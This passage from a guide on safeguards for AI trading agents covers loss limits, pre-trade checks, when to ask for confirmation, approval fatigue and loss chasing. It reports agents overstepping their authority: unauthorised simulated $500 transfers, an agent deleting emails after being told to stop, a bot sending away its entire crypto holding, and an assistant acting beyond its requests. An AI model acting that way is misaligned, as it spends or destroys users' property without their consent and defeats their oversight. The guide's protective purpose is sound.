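The amount a customer finally paid depended partly on the broker. The Lincoln Daily News reported that OANDA forgave its clients' negative balances. In Euromoney's *FXCM CEO reveals next steps post-SNB disaster*, FXCM's chief executive blamed the banks for failing to provide prices. But according to Euromoney's *Spread-betting poster-child IG in the line of fire post-SNB*, FXCM had still traded about $200 million at prices between 1.17 and 1.20 in the first minute, and some IG customers asked why IG had found nobody to trade with.

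Most of the loss came from leverage. Someone who held 10,000 francs' worth of euros without borrowing would have lost 1,667 francs at a price of 1.00, with or without a stop. So the agent should base the size of a position on how much the user would lose if the price jumped past the stop, and treat the stop as a backup. If the user can lose $500 on a $50 share, the agent could buy 100 shares if it counted on selling at a $45 stop, but only 33 if it planned for a jump to $35. The agent chose the size of the car buyer's stock fund in the same way.

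### Losses that depend on the order itself

With some options positions, the agent has to limit the loss before it places the order. In an example from *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), an agent sells a put with a fixed price of $100 and buys a put on the same stock with a fixed price of $95. The two trades form a spread and bring in $1 a share. If the stock collapses, the agent has to buy shares at $100 but can sell them at $95, so the most it can lose on one contract is ($5 − $1) × 100 = $400.

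Without the $95 put, the agent still has to buy at $100 but has no guaranteed price at which to sell. If the stock falls to zero, the loss is ($100 − $1) × 100 = $9,900, nearly all of a $10,000 account. Selling the $100 put on its own would bring in a little more than $1, so the actual loss would be slightly smaller. If the agent had sold a call without owning the shares or buying a protective call, the potential loss would have no upper limit.

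An agent could leave out the protective put in good faith. The put costs money and usually expires worthless, so the position earns more in most months without it, and the agent's view of the stock is the same either way. The position can also lose its protection by accident, if the broker fills the sold put and the protective put separately or the agent closes the protective put first. A stop order can't replace the protective put, because after an overnight collapse in the stock, the agent can only buy back the put it sold at a much higher price.

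A cap on order size does not help much either. An order to sell one contract for $100 looks tiny, whatever the possible loss.

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 study scored 26 options-trading systems on how well they guard against this, based on their documentation and published code. The sample includes every broker interface for agents that they found, every academic system, and every open-source project with at least 20 stars on GitHub. They added nine less popular projects to cover a wider range of designs.

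| Systems | Number | Can place orders | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | Can reach unbounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' own interfaces | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Open source, 20 or more stars | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Open source, fewer stars | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 10 | 13 |

Only 4 of the 22 systems that can place orders calculate the maximum loss and enforce a limit on it before entering a position. Of the 13 that can incur unbounded losses, 4 have a pre-trade limit, but it caps only the size of the order.

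The total of 10 out of 22 overstates how common pre-trade limits outside the model are in the systems people actually use. Only 4 of the 15 brokers' interfaces and popular open-source projects enforce one. The other six systems that do are among the less popular projects, which the researchers picked for variety, and the two best-protected systems have zero and three stars.

Some of the gaps look like oversights. Webull's code contains limits on order value and quantity but doesn't apply them to options orders. Robinhood and Alpaca don't let agents sell uncovered options, so the worst case there is assignment, in which the agent has to buy 100 shares per contract at the fixed price. For the $100 put, the agent would spend $10,000 on a stock that is probably falling.

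These findings cover what the systems allow. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a real loss caused by an autonomous options agent. One researcher did the scoring, partly with a language model's help, so another researcher might have judged some borderline cases differently. A live system may also have safeguards that are not in its documentation.

The remedy is fairly simple, because the worst loss of an options position at expiry can be calculated from its terms. Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker calculate it for each order, and for each part of the order on its own, and reject the order if any of these losses is unbounded or above the account's cap. Sending both halves of a spread as one order also helps, since neither half can then fill alone. They also recommend giving the agent its own approval level for options. At most of these brokers, an agent inherits the customer's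 level, which is based on the customer's experience and finances and so is not evidence of how well the software trades.

### Limits inside and outside the model

A loss limit can be written into the model's instructions or enforced by separate software through a pre-trade check, which tests each order before it reaches the market. The software reads the account data from the broker, calculates how the order would change the account, and rejects the order if it would break the limit, regardless of any justification in the model's output.

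*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested trading limits written into models' prompts. Five models traded shares and crypto in simulated accounts for about 30 days. One rule set a daily loss limit of 5% below the previous day's close, and others capped leverage, order size and the share of the account in one asset. A program then checked the models' decisions, and the models passed between 61% and 89% of the checks on the hard rules, with Qwen3-Max lowest and Gemini 3.1 Pro highest.

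Many of the failures, especially by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max, involved the cap on a single asset. The models often had the correct rule but made arithmetic errors when combining existing holdings, the planned purchase and price changes. OpenPM's models kept to their cap, but their calculation was easier because they proposed a whole portfolio at once. A few lines of ordinary code would do the harder calculation correctly every time.

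The pass rates are weaker evidence about loss limits in particular, because none of the five accounts fell more than 5.7% from its peak during the month, so they can rarely have reached the 5% daily limit. The prompt also included the line "Profit is your primary mission", which may have encouraged the models to trade close to the limits.

Evidence from real-money trading supports this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Forecasting* that the models in Prediction Arena often ignored the risk advice in their prompts, and that only the limits in code held. Their own trading agent keeps every risk limit in code. Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic trading agents, recommends per-asset, per-sector and daily limits that the model's output cannot override. It also recommends that the software check these limits against the broker's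 data, not the model's reading of the news, so that a false report cannot disable a stop.

The outside limit works only if its numbers are right. Some prototypes use a language model to turn a written policy into limits. Xia and colleagues point out that this brings unpredictability into the part of the system that should be most predictable. The user should therefore see and approve the numbers before the software enforces them.

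The model should know the loss limit and work within it, even when software outside the model also enforces it. The software can reject an order, but it can't plan a portfolio that stays well clear of the limit or explain to the user what went wrong. Developers should still design the software on the assumption that the model will sometimes fail.

### What brokers already have to check

US brokers already run pre-trade checks under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that would take a customer past a pre-set credit threshold, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirm that the rule covers both computer-generated and manually entered orders. The rule doesn't cover futures,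 which Webull's agents can trade.

The rule protects the broker and the market but does little to limit the customer's loss. Someone who buys $10,000 of shares with their own cash and loses $9,000 never owes the broker anything, so a credit threshold gives the broker no reason to intervene. A broker could use the same controls to enforce the customer's own loss limit, but the rule doesn't require it.

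The rule is still a good model for who should control a limit. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires the broker to keep its financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", and allows only the broker to adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of examination findings, criticises firms that raised thresholds without approval or did not restore them after a temporary increase. For a trading agent, the equivalent is that the user sets the limit, the software enforces it, and the model cannot change the limit or how it is enforced.

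### What the agent should do at the limit

Once the account reaches the limit, the agent should stop opening positions. That includes adding to an existing position and selling options, even though selling options brings in cash.

It should then cancel pending orders that would add risk. An order to buy a share at $38 fills when the price drops to $38, so a forgotten order can enlarge a position as the price falls. Orders that reduce risk, such as a stop order on shares the account holds, should normally stay. The LiveMACE rule is too broad because it cancels every active order and suspends the agent's trading for the rest of the session. In a real account, this could remove the stops and leave the agent unable to close a position that is still losing money.

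The agent should close or hold the remaining positions according to what the user agreed to beforehand. Wang and colleagues' agent closes a position that has lost more than a fixed share of its cost, but when the whole account's drawdown passes a threshold, it only stops opening new positions. That is a reasonable starting point for shares bought with cash. With borrowed money or uncovered options, the agent should usually close the positions, since waiting can cost more than the account holds. If it closes a spread, it should close both halves together or buy back the option it sold first, because selling the protective put first would turn the $400 risk into the $9,900 one.

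The agent should report at once. If the car buyer's stock fund falls 36% while the bonds hold their value, the account is worth $8,488. The agent should give that figure, the limit, and how it measured the loss. It should also say which orders it cancelled, what it still holds, and that it will buy nothing more until the user replies. After reaching a daily limit, it can start again the next day if the mandate allows, but after reaching a limit on the total loss, it should wait until the user replies, however long that takes.

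Only the user can raise the loss limit, and the agent should take particular care with a request to raise it just after a loss. The agent must never raise the limit itself, even indirectly, for example by measuring losses from today's value instead of the deposit, ignoring an earlier peak, or moving the trade to another account. It can always stop trading before reaching the limit.

### Whether selling locks in the loss

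Many investors would object to any limit that makes the agent sell, because prices often recover and someone who sells at the bottom misses the recovery. The SEC's bulletin partly supports this objection, warning that a brief dip during the day can trigger a stop at a price much worse than the day's close. Suppose the car buyer's $4,200 is in 42 shares of a fund at $100, with a stop at $90. If the price dips to $88 in the morning and the stop sells the shares there, the buyer gets $3,696. If the fund then closes at $97, the shares would have been worth $4,074.

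A tight limit makes this likely. If stock prices have no trend and a standard deviation of 16% a year, an account wholly in stocks has a 2Φ(−10/16), or about 53%, chance of falling 10% below its deposit at some point within a year, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. An agent that sold at that limit would sell the stocks of about half of such users within a year, even if nothing unusual happened. For the car buyer, with 42% in stocks and a 15% limit, the chance is only about 3% if the bonds stay steady.

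Selling can also make the fall worse if thousands of customers use the same model with similar limits, because their agents may all sell the same stock within minutes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends that, where several agents trade the same stock, a breached limit should halt the agent instead of selling its position.

But an account worth $8,488 has lost $1,512 whether or not the agent sells, so the phrase "locks in" is misleading. Selling only determines what the user owns next. The decision to sell should depend on whether the user would buy the same holdings today with $8,488. They usually would if the holdings are a broad fund and they won't need the money for decades. They may not want shares in one failing company, and they almost certainly wouldn't want a leveraged position that the broker may soon sell anyway. An option that expires on Friday has little time to recover.

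So the objection is a good reason not to sell diversified holdings automatically, but it is not a reason to go without a limit. An agent that stops buying, cancels its pending purchases and reports to the user does not lock in any losses. With the account at $8,488, the car buyer's agent can wait for a reply without selling. Another 35% fall in the stock fund would cost about $940 and leave roughly $7,550, which is still above the $7,000 the buyer needs for the cheaper car.

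## When to ask the user for confirmation

Waiting for the car buyer's reply does little harm because the agent has already stopped trading. Deciding when to ask before an ordinary trade is harder, since each question takes some of the user's attention, and a user who gets too many may stop reading them.

### What counts as confirmation

Confirmation is the user's approval of a specific order or plan before the agent carries it out. It differs from a notification, such as the one Robinhood sends, which reaches the user after the trade, when they can respond to a mistake but can't prevent it. It also differs from general consent, such as "you can trade stocks without asking me", which the user gives before the trade but without a particular order in mind.

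An agent can also check its own orders. Robinhood's order-review tool, for example, gives its warnings to the agent, which then decides whether to continue. This check may catch an order that the account can't pay for, but it doesn't mean the user has approved the order. Neither does a confirmation step that the agent can complete by itself.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well personal agents remember when users want to be interrupted, treats questions about missing facts, such as a budget or a recipient, separately from requests for permission. To count as a request for permission, the agent's message must point to a specific action, so "Shall I continue?" is too general. The log must also record that the agent stopped before taking the action. By this standard, the car buyer gave no confirmation by answering the agent's four questions, but would give it by approving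 the first purchases in the written mandate.

### Four forms of confirmation

| What the user approves | Protects against | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every order | Any order the user recognises as wrong | A reply for each trade, and fading attention |
| Orders above a threshold | Large single mistakes | Small mistakes can add up |
| A plan | A misread mandate | Conditions may change before the agent finishes |
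| Nothing, but the user can object during a delay | Mistakes the user notices in time | No protection while the user is away |

The threshold for asking should apply to the total the agent puts into one asset over, say, a week. If the agent had to ask only about individual orders above $500, it could put $3,150 into one company through seven orders of $450 without asking. As with loss limits, the threshold should also count the possible loss and not just the price of the order.

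Approving a plan saves the user time, but a long plan may need another check partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents on multi-step tasks. People finished 13.5% faster when the agent asked for confirmation at chosen points during the task than when it asked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checks during the task. They caught errors earlier and had less work to redo. A user can't undo a completed trade, so an agent that is rebuilding a whole portfolio has even more reason to check in after the first few orders.

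If a trade is cheap to undo, the agent can tell the user about it, wait a set time, and go ahead unless the user objects. A user who objects an hour after the agent buys a broad stock fund can sell it for a small trading cost, plus or minus any change in the price. The delay is a poor safeguard for sending crypto to a stranger, because nobody can reverse the transfer if the user slept through the wait.

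A sensible arrangement for most users is to approve the plan once, approve any large or unusual order separately, and get notifications about the rest.

### A rule for asking

Let p be the chance that the user would object to a trade, L the cost of making it against their wishes, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

p × L > c.

Zhou and colleagues trace this kind of reasoning about single decisions to work by Horvitz. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses a longer formula, with separate terms for the interruption, the effort of answering, a wrong action and any loss of privacy. For a trading agent, c also includes what the user might lose while the agent waits. L should be a plausible bad loss rather than an average result, because a gamble the user didn't want is still a mistake even if it pays off.

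Suppose the car buyer's bond fund pays out $40 and the agent could reinvest it in the same fund. The user would object perhaps 2% of the time, and undoing the purchase would cost about $2, so the expected loss from not asking (p × L) is 4 cents. If asking takes a minute of the user's time and that minute is worth $1, the agent should reinvest without asking.

Another user's mandate allows any stock fund, and the agent wants to move $2,000 from a broad fund into one that holds only chipmakers. There might be a 40% chance that the user would object. The new fund could easily fall 15% further than the old one before the user noticed, which would cost $300, so p × L is $120. Asking costs $1 of the user's time and perhaps $5 for a day's delay, so the agent should ask.

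The rule applies only to trades within the mandate. If the user has ruled out options trading, the agent needs permission to buy an option even if p × L is only a few cents.

The rule's weakness is that the agent has to estimate p. If it puts the chance of an objection to the chipmaker fund at 1%, p × L drops to $3 and it buys the fund without asking. An agent that misreads the mandate will probably misjudge p for the same reason. If it thinks "grow it" means fast growth, it will consider the chipmaker fund an obvious choice and see no reason to ask.

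Models sometimes misjudge when to ask for confirmation. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) tested whether models could tell if an agent should carry out a proposed action, ask about it or refuse it. The strongest general-purpose models got about 70% to 73% right. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly in only 3.7% of the cases where it should have acted, but it would have gone ahead in more than 57% of the cases where it should have asked.

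Higher stakes don't reliably make models more careful. In the paired tasks described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and in 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers in the simulation after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. Newer models may do better, but a user can't tell from a confident message whether the agent's estimate is accurate.

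Some confirmation requests should not depend on the agent's judgment. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that a fixed policy, tied to particular tools, determine which actions count as high-impact. A broker's software could require approval for any order above a set threshold, the first trade in a new kind of product, and any transfer out of the account. The agent would decide whether to ask about other actions, but it could not skip a required request.

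### The mistaken $250,000 transfer

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger on X a small gift of crypto but instead sent its entire holding of one token. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the loss at about a quarter of a million dollars, based on the bot's own post. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who created the bot, estimates $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. These figures are all uncertain because selling that many tokens at once would probably have pushed the price down.

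Pash had given the bot a wallet with $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the bot's name and gave the bot 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The bot began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

Then the bot's session crashed, and Pash had to start a new one. The bot reread its old messages and resumed the habit, but it had never recorded that it already owned the 52 million tokens. When someone asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency), the bot bought around $300 of its own token. It checked its balance only after the purchase, found 52 million tokens, treated them all as newly bought, and sent everything.

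Accounts of the bot's instructions differ, but none of the versions reported would have stopped the transfer. Pash writes that he told it to be itself and have fun, ForkLog reports that he asked it to turn the $50,000 into $1 million, and Finder adds that the instructions included "make no mistakes".

The asking rule would not have helped either. The bot treated the transfer as a $300 gift, like those it had sent before, so both p and L seemed small. Requiring Pash to approve every transfer might also have failed if the bot had written the request, because the request would have described a gift of about $300. A $1,000 threshold in the wallet's software, based on the value of the tokens actually leaving the wallet, would have allowed the usual gifts and stopped this one.

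Robinhood's early list of tools doesn't include one for sending money to a stranger, but an agent could make a similar mistake when selling shares. Suppose a user owns 500 shares, buys 10 more, and the next day asks the agent to sell what they bought yesterday. If the agent has lost its record that the user already owned 500, it might sell all 510.

### Why people approve by habit

Asking for confirmation more often does not make an agent proportionally safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

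Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. That alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

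Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and people guarding their savings may well be more careful. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the hastier ones, which would explain part of the drop.

These results affect the asking rule, which assumes that the user will spot a bad trade. If the user spots only a share h of bad trades, asking prevents an expected loss of h × p × L. For the chipmaker fund, p × L was $120 and asking cost $6. At h = 17%, the request is worth about $20, so the agent should still ask. At h = 5%, it is worth $6, which only equals its cost. The rates for trading are surely different, but dozens of trivial requests can lower h enough that an important request is no longer worth its cost.

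Besides approving actions out of fatigue, people also approve things they never asked for when these look helpful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. The 34 people who had to approve every action still allowed these seven 40% of the time, and 12 of the 34 accepted $12 travel insurance that nobody had requested.

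Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the unrequested actions then came up for approval, the group approved 67% of them. Some members joined after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is not perfectly fair. But "ask" is less cautious than it sounds because it only postpones the decision, so a user who never wants to trade options should choose "never".

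Many users eventually turn confirmation requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that missing or ineffective user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the user had approved a request that was too unclear to judge. Some reports involved both.

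People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of the rejected plans may be requests for changes, but even that suggests people read the plan. This is a good reason for a trading agent to ask the user to confirm the whole portfolio once instead of each order in it.

An agent should also be careful about what it infers from the user's replies. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, recommends against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. It also recommends distinguishing rejection of one action from rejection of a whole approach. After twenty approvals in a row, a trading agent may suggest a higher confirmation threshold, but it shouldn't raise the threshold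 itself. If the user rejects an order for Ford shares, the agent should find out whether they dislike the price or don't want carmakers at all before it proposes another carmaker order.

### What an informed request contains

Suppose a user with $10,000 allows the agent to buy individual shares, and the agent wants to buy 60 shares of Halden, an invented chipmaker, at about $50 each. A bad request would be:

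> Halden has strong momentum and this looks like a great entry point. Shall I go ahead?

The user can't tell from this how much the agent will spend or what they could lose. It also pushes them towards yes. A good request for the same trade would be:

> I propose buying 60 shares of Halden at no more than $51 each, for up to $3,060, which is 31% of your account. You would lose all of that if the company fails, and a 30% fall would cost you about $920. Halden's sales grew 20% last year, and I expect them to keep growing, but I could be wrong, and the price may already reflect this. You could instead put the money in the broad stock fund you already own, or leave it in cash. This proposal expires at 3:30 pm today, or sooner if the price goes above $51 or below $47. If you don't reply, I won't buy.

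*Designing for Doubt* recommends that the agent name the specific action and its key details, so that the user authorises something concrete. The request should also include an alternative, because a user who sees only one option may approve it just to get the money invested. It should be short, since few users will read a full page about every trade.

The broker's software, not the model, should fill in the order, its cost and the largest possible loss in the confirmation request. Few users can check the largest possible loss on an options position, and the agent Lobstar Wilde would have given the wrong amount by mistake. The broker should then accept only the order the user saw and approved, so it should reject the order if the agent later changes 60 shares to 90.

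### Robinhood's approval settings

Robinhood's protection depends on which agent the customer uses. Robinhood turns trade approvals on by default for agents built inside its app. The setting appears to require approval for every trade or none, with no option to require it only for large or unusual trades.

For an outside agent, approval depends more on the customer's instructions and the AI application. At launch, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". On its support page, Robinhood warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. For the credit card it launched at the same time, Robinhood let customers choose to approve each purchase manually.

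The AI application may add its own approval step. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by its permission settings, and users could not give it in advance. Most of the other agents relied on frequent requests, automated review that users could barely inspect, or both. The study did not test trading, so customers should check what their application does before funding the account.

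A customer shouldn't rely on just telling an outside agent to ask first. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety director at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but wait for her approval before acting. Her inbox was so large that the software compressed the conversation to make room and lost the instruction. According to her messages, which Willison reproduced, the agent started deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop. An approval step in the broker's software would still work even if the agent lost the instruction.

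According to Finder, customers of the broker Public approve each agent before it goes live. This works like approving a plan, so it protects the customer only to the extent that the plan specifies what the agent will do.

### A crash at night, a late approval and silence

Suppose a user holds $2,000 in crypto, which trades around the clock, and it falls 25% while they are asleep. The mandate doesn't cover such a fall. If the agent sells at $1,500 and the price recovers by 10%, the user misses a gain of $150. If it holds and the price falls another 10%, the user loses $150 more. The agent has no good reason to expect one over the other, so it should keep the position the user chose, buy nothing more, and message the user. But if the fall takes the account to an agreed loss limit, the agent should follow the instructions for that limit without asking again.

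Waiting for the user's reply is much more dangerous with borrowed money, so before the agent opens a leveraged position, it should ask the user what to do in an overnight crash. If the user doesn't answer, the agent shouldn't hold such a position overnight.

In the next case, the agent sends the Halden request at 10 am and the user approves it at 2 pm. If the price has risen to $56, the agent should not buy, and should send a new request if the trade still makes sense. If the price has fallen to $42 because Halden lost its largest customer, the reason for buying may no longer hold, so the request has a lower price limit as well as an upper one. Even within those limits, the agent should ask again if important news arrives after the user approves.

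If the user doesn't reply to a request, the agent should treat silence as a no. It can send one reminder before the request expires, but it shouldn't repeat the request every hour, because the user might eventually approve it just to stop the messages. The agent can treat silence as consent only for small, easily reversed trades that the user has agreed it may make after a delay unless they object. If the user hasn't responded to anything for several weeks, they may not be seeing the messages, so the agent should stop making those trades until it hears from them.

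## Trading to recover losses

A user who has just lost $1,500 may approve a trade they would have rejected the day before, and an agent may propose such a trade. Asking the user to confirm does little to prevent this, because the loss affects their judgement.

### What counts as loss chasing

Loss chasing means taking more risk to win back an earlier loss. Suppose an agent buys 60 shares of the invented chipmaker Halden at $50 and the price falls to $40, a loss of $600. The agent then buys 60 more so that the position will break even at $45 instead of $50. This is loss chasing because the agent made the second purchase to recover the $600, and would have had no reason to buy Halden at $40 if the user had never owned it.

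Rebalancing, which means trading to restore a portfolio's planned proportions, is sensible but can look much like loss chasing in the account's records. The car buyer's mandate put $4,200 of $10,000, or 42%, in a stock fund. If the fund falls 20% and nothing else changes, the account is worth $9,160 and only 37% of it is in stocks. Buying $487 of the fund restores the 42%. The agent would also have to buy stocks if the bonds had risen and the user had lost nothing. Unlike loss chasing, rebalancing has a limit, because it never takes the stock fund above its planned share.

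An agent may also buy more because it has learned something. If Halden falls along with the whole market and then wins a large new customer, it may be a better purchase at $40 than it was at $50. The agent can check its reasoning by asking whether it would recommend the same purchase to someone who had never owned the shares. This check can fail, since a language model can write a plausible case for almost any share. The agent should therefore rely on specific evidence that is newer than the original purchase, and keep the position within the mandate's limits.

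The disposition effect is the habit of selling winners and keeping losers. An agent with this habit might sell a share that is up $600 and keep its losing position in Halden, without placing any new bet. This changes which risks stay in the account, whereas loss chasing adds risk. But both habits depend on what the user paid, and one theory helps to explain both.

### Reference points

In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge a result as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. According to the summary of the theory in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), they tend to avoid risk when they are ahead of that point and seek it when they are behind. An investor's reference point is often the purchase price or the deposit, but it can also be the account's highest value.

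As a simplified example, suppose a gain of x dollars feels worth √x and a loss of x dollars feels like −2√x, so losses weigh twice as much as equal gains. A user has $8,500 left from a $10,000 deposit and can bet $1,500 on a fair coin flip, ending with either $10,000 or $7,000.

| Reference point | Keep the $8,500 | Take the bet |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (the deposit) | −77 | −55 |
| $8,500 (today's value) | 0 | −19 |

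The bet feels better than keeping the money if the user measures from the deposit, but worse if they measure from today's value, even though the dollars are the same. Because of the square root, the first $1,500 of loss counts for 77 but a second $1,500 adds only 32, so a user measuring from the deposit would feel more relief at getting back to even than pain at losing again.

The agent should measure its loss limit from the deposit or the account's peak value, but it should use the account's current value to decide what to buy.

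### Whether a past loss should affect the next trade

The usual argument against trading to recover losses is that a trade can change only what happens after it. Imagine two users with $8,500 each, the same needs and the same mandate. One deposited $10,000 and lost $1,500, and the other deposited $8,500 yesterday. Every trade has the same possible results for both, so a purchase that is too risky for one is too risky for the other. Economists call the lost $1,500 a sunk cost, meaning money that no decision can bring back.

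This argument is sound if the two users differ only in their history. In practice, a loss often changes something else as well.

After a loss, the user has less money left to lose. The car buyer's agent planned for stocks to fall up to 35%, which would leave the account at $8,530, just above the $8,500 limit. If the agent rebalances after the first 20% by buying $487 of stocks, and the fall then reaches 35%, the account drops to $8,439, below the limit. The agent should therefore skip the purchase, even though it would be normal for someone with no dollar limit.

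Most current models seem to become more careful when they have less to bet with. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker, reducing one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100. Most models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. The experiment did not test loss chasing, because the researchers assigned the smaller stacks and the models had not lost the chips through play.

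Having less money is occasionally a reason to take more risk. A student who has $8,500 and owes $9,000 in tuition might gamble if the college won't accept partial payment, though borrowing $500 is nearly always better. The reason to gamble is the shortfall rather than any earlier loss, since a student who never had more than $8,500 would face the same choice.

Losses can also be evidence that the strategy is bad. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that its strategy's true win rate is equally likely to be 55% or 45%. After three wins and seven losses, the odds that the rate is 55% are multiplied by (0.45/0.55)⁴, or about 0.45, so the probability drops from 50% to 31%. The agent should then put less money into the strategy.

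It takes many trades to learn much from a win rate. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the company Hygentra's test of four of its own trading agents. One agent won 42.5% of 1,507 trades but needed 44.6% to break even. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate ran from 40.1% to 45.0%, so even this record could not rule out that the strategy breaks even.

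Tax is the clearest case in which the purchase price matters. In the United States, an investor can use a loss from a sale in a taxable account to offset gains from other sales. If the user has a $600 gain elsewhere and pays 15% tax on it, selling Halden at a $600 loss saves $90. The law postpones the saving if the user buys the same shares within 30 days before or after the sale. The agent may therefore need to place different orders for two users who have identical holdings but paid different prices.

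None of this supports a bigger bet to get back to even. Having less money and seeing poor results are normally reasons to take less risk, and the tax rule is a reason to sell. An agent can consider past losses, but to place a larger order after a loss, it needs a reason that would also apply to someone who had not lost money.

### Language models at a slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether language models chase losses. Six models played a simulated slot machine. Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B are small models that anyone can download, and the others were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Each game started with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. The best choice was to stop immediately, although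 some prompts did not include the odds.

Every bet was $10 in half the games, and in the other half the model chose any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100. The researchers tested each betting rule with 32 versions of the prompt and ran 1,600 games per model under each rule. A game ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt.

With fixed bets, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its own bets, with rates from 5% to 72%. LLaMA-3.1-8B had the largest increase, from 0.4% to 72.3%.

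Lee and colleagues measure loss chasing by how much the stake grows, as a share of the balance, in the round after a loss. If rₜ is the bet in round t divided by the balance, and 𝓛 is the set of losing rounds that the model followed with another decision, the measure is

I = (1/|𝓛|) Σ max(0, (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ) / rₜ), summed over the rounds t in 𝓛.

For example, a model with $100 loses a $10 bet, for which r is 10%. If it then bets $20 of its remaining $90, r rises to 22.2%, an increase of 122%. If it bets $5, r falls and the round counts as zero. If it repeats the $10 bet, r still rises to 11.1%, an increase of 11%, because the balance has shrunk.

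After a single loss, the share of the balance that models bet rose by 58% on average when they chose their bets, compared with 10% when the bet was fixed. This measure ignores decreases, so a model that bet 10% or 20% of its balance at random would score 25% without reacting to losses. The share also rose by 28% after a single win, so some of the increase after losses is probably variation in the stakes, or a tendency to bet more after any result.

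Larger bets do not seem to explain why models went bankrupt more often when they could choose how much to bet. The researchers gave three of the models the same maximum bet under both rules, from $10 to $70. Under the fixed rule, the model had to bet the maximum every round, and under the other it could bet any amount up to the maximum. The bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the models could choose. With a $70 maximum, GPT-4o-mini bet only $15 to $20 on average, but it played 17 to 20 rounds.

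A further experiment gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one more freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The experiment sets a $70 stake every round | 2% |
| The model picks one stake of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to $100 each round | 80% |

The bankruptcy rate rose sharply only when the model could choose again after a loss. Lee and colleagues conclude that loss chasing happens at this choice. In a simpler repeat of the experiment, letting the model choose again raised the bankruptcy rate from 6% to 82% for LLaMA and from 1% to 15% for Gemma.

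These contrasts may exaggerate the role of loss chasing. Someone who loses $70 out of $100 can't afford the same stake again, and with a fixed stake LLaMA usually stopped at its first loss. When it could choose a new stake each round, it played about 16 rounds, and in a game that loses money on average, playing longer leads to ruin even if the bets never grow. In the repeat, only 56 of LLaMA's 100 fixed-stake games and 21 of Gemma's included any bets. The experiment is good evidence that letting a model repeatedly choose its stake is dangerous, but it does not fully separate the effect of bigger bets from that of longer games.

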